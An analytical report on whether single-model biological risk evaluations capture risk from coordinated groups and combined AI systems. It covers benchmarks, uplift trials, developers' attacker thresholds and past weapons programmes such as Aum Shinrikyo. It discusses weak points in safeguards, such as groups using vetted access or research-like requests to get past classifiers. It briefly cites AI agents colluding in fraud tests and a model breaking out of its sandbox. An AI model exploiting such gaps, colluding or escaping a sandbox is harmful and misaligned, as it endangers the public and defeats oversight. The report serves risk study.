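# Coordinated Groups and Combined AI Systems in Biological Risk Evaluation

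## What a biological risk evaluation of one AI model measures

A biological risk evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone deliberately cause harm with a biological agent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run these evaluations before release, and outside organisations run some on their behalf. Most are single-model evaluations, which test what one AI model can do or help a user do, without other AI models or cooperating people. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

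In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic judged that the model gives only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons. Even if that judgement is right, it covers only one model. People who mean harm may have accomplices with different skills, accounts with several AI companies and specialised biological software. The finding also applies to a group if the obstacles that stop a lone user stop the group too, but it may apply poorly if the group's members and tools make up for one another's gaps. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what the tests measure and what they leave out.

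### The risk chain and its terms

An attack succeeds only if every stage leading to it succeeds. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe this risk chain in broad stages: a person forms a harmful intention, develops it into a biological idea and then into data, produces a living agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. If a model raised the chance of success in planning from one half to certainty and changed nothing else, the chance of a completed attack would double, but it would stay at zero for someone who could not do the laboratory work.

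Evaluators cannot run the chain from end to end, so they look for uplift at particular stages, meaning the improvement in a person's or group's performance that comes from access to an AI system. Marginal risk, a related term, is the risk a model adds to what is possible with everything already available, and its size depends on what evaluators count as available. Peppin and colleagues use the internet as the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses other open-weight models, which anyone can download and which their developers can no longer monitor or withdraw. Beam is also open-weight, and the company calls its contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial relative to those models. Under that baseline, each release in a long series could add an immaterial amount while the total grew. The comparison also treats rival models as alternatives, but a model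 that adds little as a replacement for another may add more when someone uses the two together.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions convey poorly. Sceptics of AI-assisted attacks rely heavily on it in their arguments. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, accept that written tests miss the physical part of this skill, but add that expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other bottlenecks. Because people learn it partly from colleagues, a group may have enough tacit knowledge even when no single member does.

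A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes company safety policies as nested if-then commitments built on such thresholds, and finds that they differ widely in how precisely they describe the attacker. For example, in the system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the model Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the "CB-1" threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the "CB-2" threshold for novel ones. The company calls this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

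### Three kinds of test

Zhang divides misuse evaluations into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Anthropic used all three for Claude Opus 4.6.

Automated assessments give a model questions or computer-based tasks and score its output, without a human user. The best-known biological example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Its original version has 322 questions, some with images, about troubleshooting experiments in virology laboratories. The questions cover methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but leave out overtly hazardous material. In the format that Reflection AI used, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Guessing rarely earns credit, because four statements allow sixteen possible selections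 and ten allow more than a thousand.

Ho and Berg quote an average score of 22.1% for virologists with internet access answering questions in their own sub-areas. The leading model scored 43.8% when the test came out in 2025 (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that later model, and *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

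A revised VCT with 279 questions followed in July 2026. Reflection AI ran the 107 questions that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on these, Beam scored 52%, and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open-weight models compared, scored 56.4%. Models that anyone can download now answer such questions far better than the experts did. These scores don't establish whether open-weight models match Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the question sets differ.

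Ho and Berg argue that a low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because question sets almost never capture the complications of real work. SecureBio has a test of its own, and its *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries or probe the limits of a model's knowledge in open conversation. For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio researchers with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with two pre-release versions. In one exchange, they gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. A question set with fixed answers could not have revealed this. However, the result depends on the specialists, and another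 three might have found other strengths and gaps.

An uplift trial compares participants who have AI access with participants who do not. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one that Anthropic ran. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One arm had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Reflection AI ran a small variant that compared two models. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous task, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nobody carried out any laboratory work.

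The settings that each test holds fixed are easiest to see side by side.

| Test | AI system | People | Time | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, as run by Reflection AI | One model at a time | None | One reply per question, repeated three times | None |
| Red-teaming of GPT-5.5 by SecureBio | Two versions of one model | Three specialists | About 22 hours in total | The specialists' own expertise |
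| Anthropic trial, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | Claude, or no model | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to two days | Basic internet resources |
| Beam trial by Reflection AI | One assigned model each | 20 novices | Five hours | None |

The "groups" in the Anthropic trial are the arms of an experiment, and ten people in one arm may each work alone. By contrast, teams wrote the plans in an early exercise at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and novices in a 2026 trial could consult models from several companies. Both studies compared people with AI access to people without it, so neither isolates what an extra person or an extra model contributes.

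### Why developers test models one at a time

Much of the reason is practical. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions for eight days, 2 to 9 April, which is enough time for an automated test but hardly enough for a trial with teams of people. Benchmarks are also the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies, as Ho and Berg point out. Every additional person or tool adds variation that makes the next model harder to compare with the last. In mid-2025, benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

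A company can also retrain, restrict or withhold its own model, but not a competitor's. If a test showed that two companies' models were dangerous only in combination, neither company's capability thresholds would determine which company should act. Testing one model with everything else held constant avoids this problem, because any difference in the result then comes from that model.

The practice has left gaps even in simple comparisons between models. In 2025 Ho and Berg found that it is rarely known how one company's model would perform on another company's private tests. SecureBio has since partly closed this gap with a public dashboard that covers nine companies' models under identical configurations, though each score still describes a single model.

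### Three departures from the test setting

Outside the test, several people may work together, one or more people may combine several AI systems, or a large number of people may use the same model independently. Only the first two are forms of coordination.

A coordinated group is two or more people who share a harmful aim and divide the work. Suppose one member can plan but has no laboratory skill, while the other has the skill but cannot plan. If evaluators test them separately, both will fail to complete the chain with or without the model, and the evaluators will record no effect on the outcome. If the pair lacks one further ability and the model supplies it, the effect appears only when evaluators test the two together. Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, whereas organised groups can turn the same gain into operational capacity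 by pooling skills and infrastructure. This is reasoning about how uplift should vary, and they offer no experiment that directly compares groups with individuals. Working in a group also has drawbacks, since members must trust and understand one another, and each recruit is another person who might reveal the plan.

One person can combine AI systems alone, by giving one model's output to a second model or by having a general-purpose model operate a biological tool. Biological tools are specialised software, often AI-based, that predicts or designs biological molecules or sequences. According to Chan and colleagues, software that lets a model plan and use external tools can make it more capable than the model by itself. Some evaluations already account for such combinations, including a SecureBio set of nine tasks in which language models work with biological tools.

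If N unconnected users each have the same small probability p of causing harm, independently of one another, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when that product is small. Adding users raises N without changing p, so a single-model evaluation can still inform an estimate of risk from mass use, provided someone multiplies by the number of users. Cooperation and combined AI systems change p itself, and multiplying results from tests of one person with one model does not account for that change.

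The interpretation of the Beam trial depends on whether novices work alone or in a group. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the median was zero for both models. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that arm's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, and the median is a fair guide to what a typical novice would manage alone. A group could discard its members' failed plans and keep the best one, if anyone in it could recognise which was best, so the highest score is a better guide for such a group. With twenty participants and one outlier, the trial is too small to support a conclusion about groups either way.

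### The sceptical view of 2024 and what followed

All of this assumes that AI models raise biological risk. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued that the evidence for this was thin. They examined whether language models give attackers better access to information and planning, and whether biological tools help them design harmful agents. For language models, they found that the studies with an internet baseline reported no statistically significant uplift, or, for Anthropic's Claude 3, a minor uplift of unclear significance. An often-cited classroom exercise that had raised alarm had no such baseline. They found that biological tools were unreliable even at their intended tasks, lacked data, and were usable mainly by people with advanced skills. They knew of no empirical study linking better information to success at the later stages of the chain. They also said that dismissing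 the possibility of AI-related biological risk would be "irresponsible", and they drew no conclusion about future models.

If one person using one model does no better than with the internet alone, a claim that five people using four models do much better needs separate evidence. But Peppin and colleagues also stressed that the hardest biological work takes organisational resources, staff and expertise in several technologies. Groups have these, and a trial with lone novices tests the people least likely to have them.

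Those early studies tested models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. By June 2025 Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Ho and Berg thought this precaution was largely justified, but they also held that existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons with AI help. Later trials found that novices made large gains on computer-based tasks but showed no significant improvement in completing laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025. Chan and colleagues reviewed this record in 2026 and concluded that uplift exists and mainly affects digital tasks. The 2024 finding of no measurable advantage over the internet is therefore out of date for digital tasks, but the criticism that nobody has traced the advantage through to the physical stages still largely holds. Chan and colleagues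 also ask evaluators to report uplift separately for different kinds of user, because uplift measured in one population is a poor guide to uplift in another.

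## The attackers that companies' safety policies describe

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by 21 April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic and Meta explicitly mention groups in their passages on CBRN weapons. It is harder to tell whether the companies' tests match these descriptions, because few companies state how many people or how much money and time they assume an attacker has.

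### Attackers in twelve policies

Four other developers each describe a single attacker. Amazon's is a non-expert in the subject, G42's is an individual with introductory biology experience, Magic's is either a non-expert or an expert, and Microsoft's has either a scientific education or a doctorate. Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly use the word "actors", which could mean one person or many. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker, and xAI gives at most a one-word category.

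The table compares the five policies with the most detailed or most widely discussed wording. The row for July 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other rows give the wording Zhang recorded in April, which usually covers all CBRN weapons together.

| Developer and policy date | Less capable attackers | More capable attackers | Groups mentioned as weapon makers |
|---|---|---|---|
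| Anthropic, April 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"; "relatively small teams" | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unchanged | "a well-resourced team" | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "an expert" | Not explicitly |
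| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None given | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science education | An existing expert with a doctorate | No |

Google DeepMind mentions groups when it discusses the theft of its models. It argues that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the level of cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class of attackers defined by RAND. The company uses this comparison to help decide how well to guard its models, but the comparison doesn't describe a group trying to build a weapon.

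Even the policies that mention groups are vague about their size and resources. A "relatively small team" could have three members or twelve, and "well-resourced" could mean a rented laboratory or a government budget. The most concrete profile in the April survey is Magic's, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and one million dollars' worth of computing. That profile is for cyberattacks, and none of the twelve policies gave as much detail for biology.

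These omissions affect how evaluators set up a test. Zhang's example is the number of attempts a model gets at a task. Counting a task as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds assumes an attacker with more time and money than allowing only five attempts does. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they want to match realistic attackers, but Zhang argues that nobody can check whether they do unless the company has specified the attacker. Two companies may also appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang proposes a taxonomy of six attributes, including organisational capacity, to make these assumptions explicit.

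The survey does not cover DeepSeek or MiniMax, which have largely not published descriptions of attackers. Both release open-weight models, so they have the least control over their models after release.

Laws have so far done little to standardise how companies describe attackers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to share how they manage risk, and the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. Zhang finds that governments addressing CBRN and cyber misuse have mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed specific technical measures. Companies therefore still have wide discretion over which attackers they plan for.

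### The attackers behind CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds assume very different attackers. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It assumes a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist and complete the work from start to finish.

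Anthropic explains in a footnote that such a team might have millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading international programmes. Under CB-1 the model makes up for a general lack of training, whereas under CB-2 it fills one missing role on a team that already has training and money. A model could therefore meet the CB-2 definition but be of little use to a lone actor, who lacks the rest of the team. This means CB-2 is already a threshold for groups, although Anthropic doesn't present it that way.

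The definition also includes a baseline for the team's situation without the model, for example a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with every release. Some groups fit neither description well. For example, a team that lacks several ordinary specialists has more than a basic background but doesn't need a world-leading expert. A model that could stand in for those specialists would probably have passed CB-1 already, so the company might still notice it, but neither threshold directs evaluators to look for this kind of help.

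Anthropic has changed its description of the more capable attacker twice in little more than a year. The version history from Anthropic (2026) shows that in March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. By April 2026 the example was a moderately resourced team backed by experts, and on 26 May it was changed to the current well-resourced team. Anthropic calls the May revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. But the revision changes what evaluators have to find. The model must now replace a scarce specialist instead of only assisting a team, and the team it works with has more resources. Requiring the model to replace a specialist makes the threshold harder to reach, while assuming a better-resourced team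 makes it easier, so the overall effect is unclear.

These changes complicate a statement that Anthropic made in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6. As Zhang reports, the company could not confidently rule out, even after extensive evaluations, that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". This was not a finding that the model provides such help. Anthropic has since judged more capable models to fall short of CB-2, but those judgements concern a different attacker and a different kind of help, so they do not show that the company can now rule out help to state programmes.

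When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it explained that the threat models behind the lower CBRN threshold, which was then in force, involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the level of risk. This reasoning applies to many unconnected users and is weaker for coordinated groups.

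For known weapons, the current policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither individual users nor relatively small teams will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its models. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The argument concerns only one developer's products. Other companies' models appear in the policy mainly as competitors, whose capabilities and safeguards Anthropic may compare with its own when it justifies a release. That comparison does not address a team that uses Claude for one part of its work and a competitor's model for another.

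### The tests beside the attackers

Anthropic's most recent evaluations did include teams. In November 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on a scenario about rare-earth elements. They had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5.2.

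A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the report with the highest overall score. However, no report in the exercise so far, with Mythos 5.2 or earlier models, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

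If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model saved people nearly nine-tenths of their time. But both the graders and the participants were judging what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than results from similar teams that worked without it. Producing a document faster is also little evidence that anyone could carry out what it describes, and the low feasibility scores suggest that most of the difficulty remained.

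The participants resembled the CB-2 attacker much more in expertise than in resources. A funded programme could spend months testing ideas and discarding the bad ones, but the 16-hour limit prevented most of that. Another mismatch is that CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a specialist whom the team lacks, while testing a team that already includes experts measures what the model adds to their expertise. To measure replacement, evaluators would need to compare a team that has the specialist with a team that has the model instead.

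Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and the relative importance of technical details. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly judged that persistent weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts. An experienced team might catch such errors, which would make the weaknesses matter less to a group than to a lone actor. The best evidence against this is that expert teams using Mythos 5.2 still scored poorly on feasibility. But the teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, so the scores may understate what they could do with better tools.

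Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. This is a fair complaint. A company can describe a team in detail and run a test with teams, but outsiders cannot check how the test relates to the description unless the company states in advance which result would cross the threshold.

For CB-1, the mismatch has less effect on the classification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises the threshold as meaningful help to "someone" with a basic technical background, although the company's policy also includes groups. Anthropic already treats those models and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so a trial with groups of novices could not change that classification. It could still show whether the safeguards are strong enough against the small teams in the policy.

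Other companies' tests match their descriptions of attackers less closely. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind relied mostly on benchmarks, which do not specify an attacker. Someone must therefore judge how much a model with a given score would help a person or group with low or medium resources.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) makes the attacker a formal part of the analysis. It applies a method that the laboratory developed with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Analysts examine the deployment environment (where and how people can use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do that would help).

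Harm requires a particular combination of all three, so the same model can present different risks with different users. For example, a model that troubleshoots experiments well may be useless to a novice without a laboratory but valuable to a trained team that has one. An analyst who follows the method would therefore have to consider the team separately, which a test of capability alone does not require.

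The laboratory uses these scenarios to set two boundaries. Red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is past the red line, developers should suspend development, release or both.

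In practice, the biological experiments measured capability. The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 on troubleshooting laboratory protocols and on hazardous knowledge, including whether they refused inappropriate requests. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it said any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling. The models are now old, so their scores matter less than this limitation. Although the laboratory's method includes the attacker, it had not yet described the attacker in enough detail to interpret its biological results.

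The framework treats collusion, in which several AI agents cooperate, as a separate area of risk. The laboratory tested agents that worked together to commit fraud, but did not assign the result a risk zone. It explained that collusion is a systemic risk, which analysts cannot assess from the relationship between a model's capability and risk alone. That reasoning should also apply to combined AI systems in biology, but the fraud experiment did not measure how several systems might contribute to a biological attack.

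### Whether safeguards for novices also stop groups

A threshold based on novices may also protect against groups, even if it doesn't mention them. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies safeguards to every ordinary user. A classifier, a filter that screens requests and answers, can block a dangerous request whether the sender works alone or in a group. If a model reaches the novice threshold before any other, the safeguards will be in place before the model becomes dangerous when used by more capable attackers.

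Anthropic's recent releases partly support this argument. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and a different model, Opus 5, answers instead. Such a broad block would inconvenience a professional team at least as much as a novice. Anthropic also applied its expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5, although it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The company therefore did not wait for proof that a model could help an expert team before restricting biological use.

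Broad safeguards hinder legitimate researchers, which creates pressure to narrow them. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. If that is right, the removed blocks were mostly false alarms. Any mistakes in that judgement would help a novice with obviously suspicious requests less than a group whose requests resemble ordinary research.

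The argument also assumes that novices gain from a model before skilled groups do, but skilled groups could gain first. Even with a model's answers, a novice may fail for lack of laboratory skill, while a trained team can use the same answers immediately. Reflection AI's conclusion that its model offers no material uplift to novices therefore provides almost no evidence about whether it would help an experienced team. OpenAI and Microsoft reduce this problem by including experts in their policies, but a lone expert is still an imperfect substitute for a group.

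Even if the order is right, the safeguards may be too weak for a capable group. Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for CB-2 than for CB-1, strong enough that even attackers with ample staff and money would be unlikely to bypass them reliably or to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen model. The company would have no reason to set two standards if protections against novices and small teams always worked against larger and richer ones.

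Vetted access is another limit. Organisations can apply through a life sciences verification programme to use Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive biological safeguards. This is a sensible way to let researchers work, but it relies on the developer's judgement of an organisation and its purpose. A coordinated group can gain some of the benefit if just one member has legitimate access, while a lone novice without an institution cannot get access this way.

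In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The case suggests that a developer can detect and stop some trained users as well as novices. It also means that a policy written only for people with basic technical backgrounds would leave out users whom a developer has already had to block.

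Safeguards have the least effect on groups that can already do the work without the model. Zhang points out that people with deep expertise need only marginal help from AI for complex operations. Even if a safeguard worked perfectly, these groups would lose some speed or reliability but keep their skills, staff and equipment. How much this loss matters depends on what they lack in practice, which cannot be determined from a description of their money and qualifications.

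## How groups succeeded and failed in past weapons programmes

Groups with money and qualified staff have tried to make biological weapons, and their records give some idea of what such groups lack. The best-studied group outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that killed people with a chemical weapon in 1994 and 1995 but whose biological programme apparently harmed nobody. State programmes had far more resources but had some of the same organisational problems. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) attributed them to one man working alone.

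### Aum Shinrikyo's people and money

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's biological work comes from a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The study's Japanese second edition, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), drew on interviews and letters from former members, several of them on death row. The cult began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school and grew from about 1,300 members in July 1987 to about 4,000 at the end of 1989. By then 390 people had become monks or nuns, which meant cutting ties with their families and handing over everything they owned.

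Aum could also afford expensive mistakes. It spent about $7 million on the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which none of its candidates won a seat. After this defeat, its founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered work on biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his account is not an independent check on it.

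Six men formed the core of Aum Shinrikyo's scientific leadership. Their fields were physics, telecommunications, agricultural engineering, virology, medicine and chemistry, and three had worked in industry or for Japan's space agency. In money and education, Aum came fairly close to the "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, although its scientists had less research experience than that description suggests.

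Asahara gave the highest ranks to followers who proved their devotion through harsh ascetic training. Able people could still reach the top this way, but the system did not select for ability. The cult eventually set up "ministries" modelled on the Japanese government, with the physicist in charge of science and technology and the head of the biological programme in charge of health. Of the cult's 10,000 members, roughly a dozen from the inner circle did the most important work and carried out the crimes themselves, including the attacks. Ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, and Bleek thinks that many did not know what they were working on.

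### Why resources did not turn reliably into capability

Keeping the work within the leadership made it easier to hide, but it also cut the programmes off from useful skills elsewhere. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Aum made the dilemma worse by doing work itself that outsiders could have done more efficiently, partly for secrecy and perhaps because the leaders thought it would be quicker and cheaper. Most of its educated recruits were young and inexperienced, and its attempt to recruit Russian engineers for the chemical programme in 1994 failed.

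The hierarchy also had mixed effects. Asahara could start and fund a programme without having to persuade anyone, but this gave authority and money to people who were badly placed to judge the technical work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win Asahara's favour. He therefore had poor information when deciding which projects to fund.

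Fear probably made honest reporting even less likely. One member, Toshihiro Ouchi, testified at his trial that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed that somebody else would step in if something was wrong. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, became distressed after taking part in a murder in 1989, and Asahara ordered his followers to lock him in a tiny cell. Nakagawa spent a month there with recorded sermons playing day and night, and later told the researchers that this had built his trust in Asahara. Such methods can hold a group together, but people who have seen them used have good reason not to tell the leader that his project is failing.

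Despite these problems, the chemical programme partly succeeded. Aum's chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people. The cult never achieved production at its purpose-built factory, though Nakagawa believed it would have done so within a few more years. The biological programme failed outright, although the cult kept returning to it and released material several times.

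Both programmes had the same leader, funding and secrecy, so these factors alone cannot explain why only one killed people. Skills are probably part of the explanation. The chemical programme had a trained chemist, while the head of the biological programme had done his research in a neighbouring field and, according to Bleek, lacked the tacit knowledge the work required. When he presented the study, Danzig also argued that biology demands a hands-on feel, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions. A single case is not enough to determine how much of the difference came from choosing the wrong people and how much from choosing a harder subject.

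Commentators disagree about how reassuring this record is. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that Aum, a small group of believers, did what many experts thought only states could do. He credits luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics with preventing much greater harm. He is right that the chemical attacks disproved the experts. Luck explains the biological failure less well, because Bleek finds that Aum would have faced several more obstacles after the ones that probably stopped it. But Bleek also blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be less inept.

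### Knowledge held by teams

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) gives reasons to think that groups better run than the Aum cult would also struggle to make biological weapons. If Aum failed because it was badly run, its failure alone is little evidence about such groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied archives and interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues that the greatest barrier is access to people with specialised knowledge, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, and that a programme can buy equipment without acquiring this knowledge.

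This knowledge tends to be spread across a team. One person may know how to do a procedure, another may recognise when it is going wrong, and a third may remember what the laboratory tried last year. Hiring one of them may not be enough, because each has relied on the others for the rest.

The Soviet programme shows how a very large organisation can lose knowledge. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside nominally civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and to keep it secret, the authorities divided the work into compartments so that staff knew little beyond their own part. Compartments limit what any one person can reveal, but they also stop researchers from learning from one another and make it harder to pass results from research to production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats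 the programme as a case of "failed integration", in which compartments and poor management kept the parts from working together.

Her chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". Both governments could pay for staff and facilities on a scale that no terrorist group could match, so organisation seems to limit what money can achieve. Her claim is about how much a programme achieves for the effort put into it. It does not imply that the programmes were harmless, since the Soviet Union did produce biological weapons.

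An International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) roundtable on the book lists the internal conditions that she considers important, including the programme's structure, whether managers rely on trust or tyranny, whether a team's skills are consistent, and whether specialists can understand one another's technical language. Aum's managers relied heavily on tyranny, and its scientific leaders came from six different fields.

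The disagreement with Bucci is about whether Aum's internal problems were peculiar to the cult. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley, found the same constraints in Aum and in South Africa's smaller state programme, and argued that secrecy makes them worse by restricting how knowledge spreads. South Africa's programme did not depend on a guru, so the comparison suggests that secrecy causes some of the problems regardless of who is in charge. Even so, secrecy might be much less of a hindrance to a small group whose members already trust one another than to a cult or a government ministry.

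### A single insider in 2001

The 2001 anthrax letters complicate any claim that groups are more dangerous than individuals. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes them as the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army research institute, had prepared and sent them alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

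In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the science behind the investigation. It found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself establish where the material had come from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI's other kinds of evidence were outside its task. The official finding is that one insider was responsible, but the science does not prove this.

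If the FBI was right, one man killed more people with a biological weapon than a cult with thousands of members and millions of dollars. He met the definition of a lone actor because he had no accomplices, but his career in a government laboratory had given him training, facilities, materials and years of contact with expert colleagues, none of whom needed to share his aim. A novice working alone has none of these advantages. An evaluation that classes both as "individuals" will miss the difference that mattered most in this case.

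### What each member adds and costs

Aum drew skills, labour and money from its members. Their donations helped to pay for laboratories, a construction specialist handled the group's purchasing, and a front company bought land. A lone insider can get some of these advantages from an employer, but someone outside an institution needs accomplices to get them.

A new member adds much less if the group already has their skill or if nobody listens to them. The risk of exposure does not fall in the same way, because a member who adds nothing can still reveal the plan. A group can limit this risk by telling members less, but then it loses some of the communication that makes cooperation worthwhile. A later calculation addresses how the gains and risks combine as a group grows.

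Aum's history also shows that exposure may not stop a group. Families complained to the authorities, a national magazine ran a seven-part series on the cult in 1989, and neighbours complained about the smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples there, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack. Aum was still able to carry out that attack more than five years after it murdered a lawyer who represented members' families. One of the murderers fled with $1.5 million and demanded part of the money in return for his silence. The leaders also ordered the killing of a member who wanted to leave, and taking part in such crimes made it harder for others to leave.

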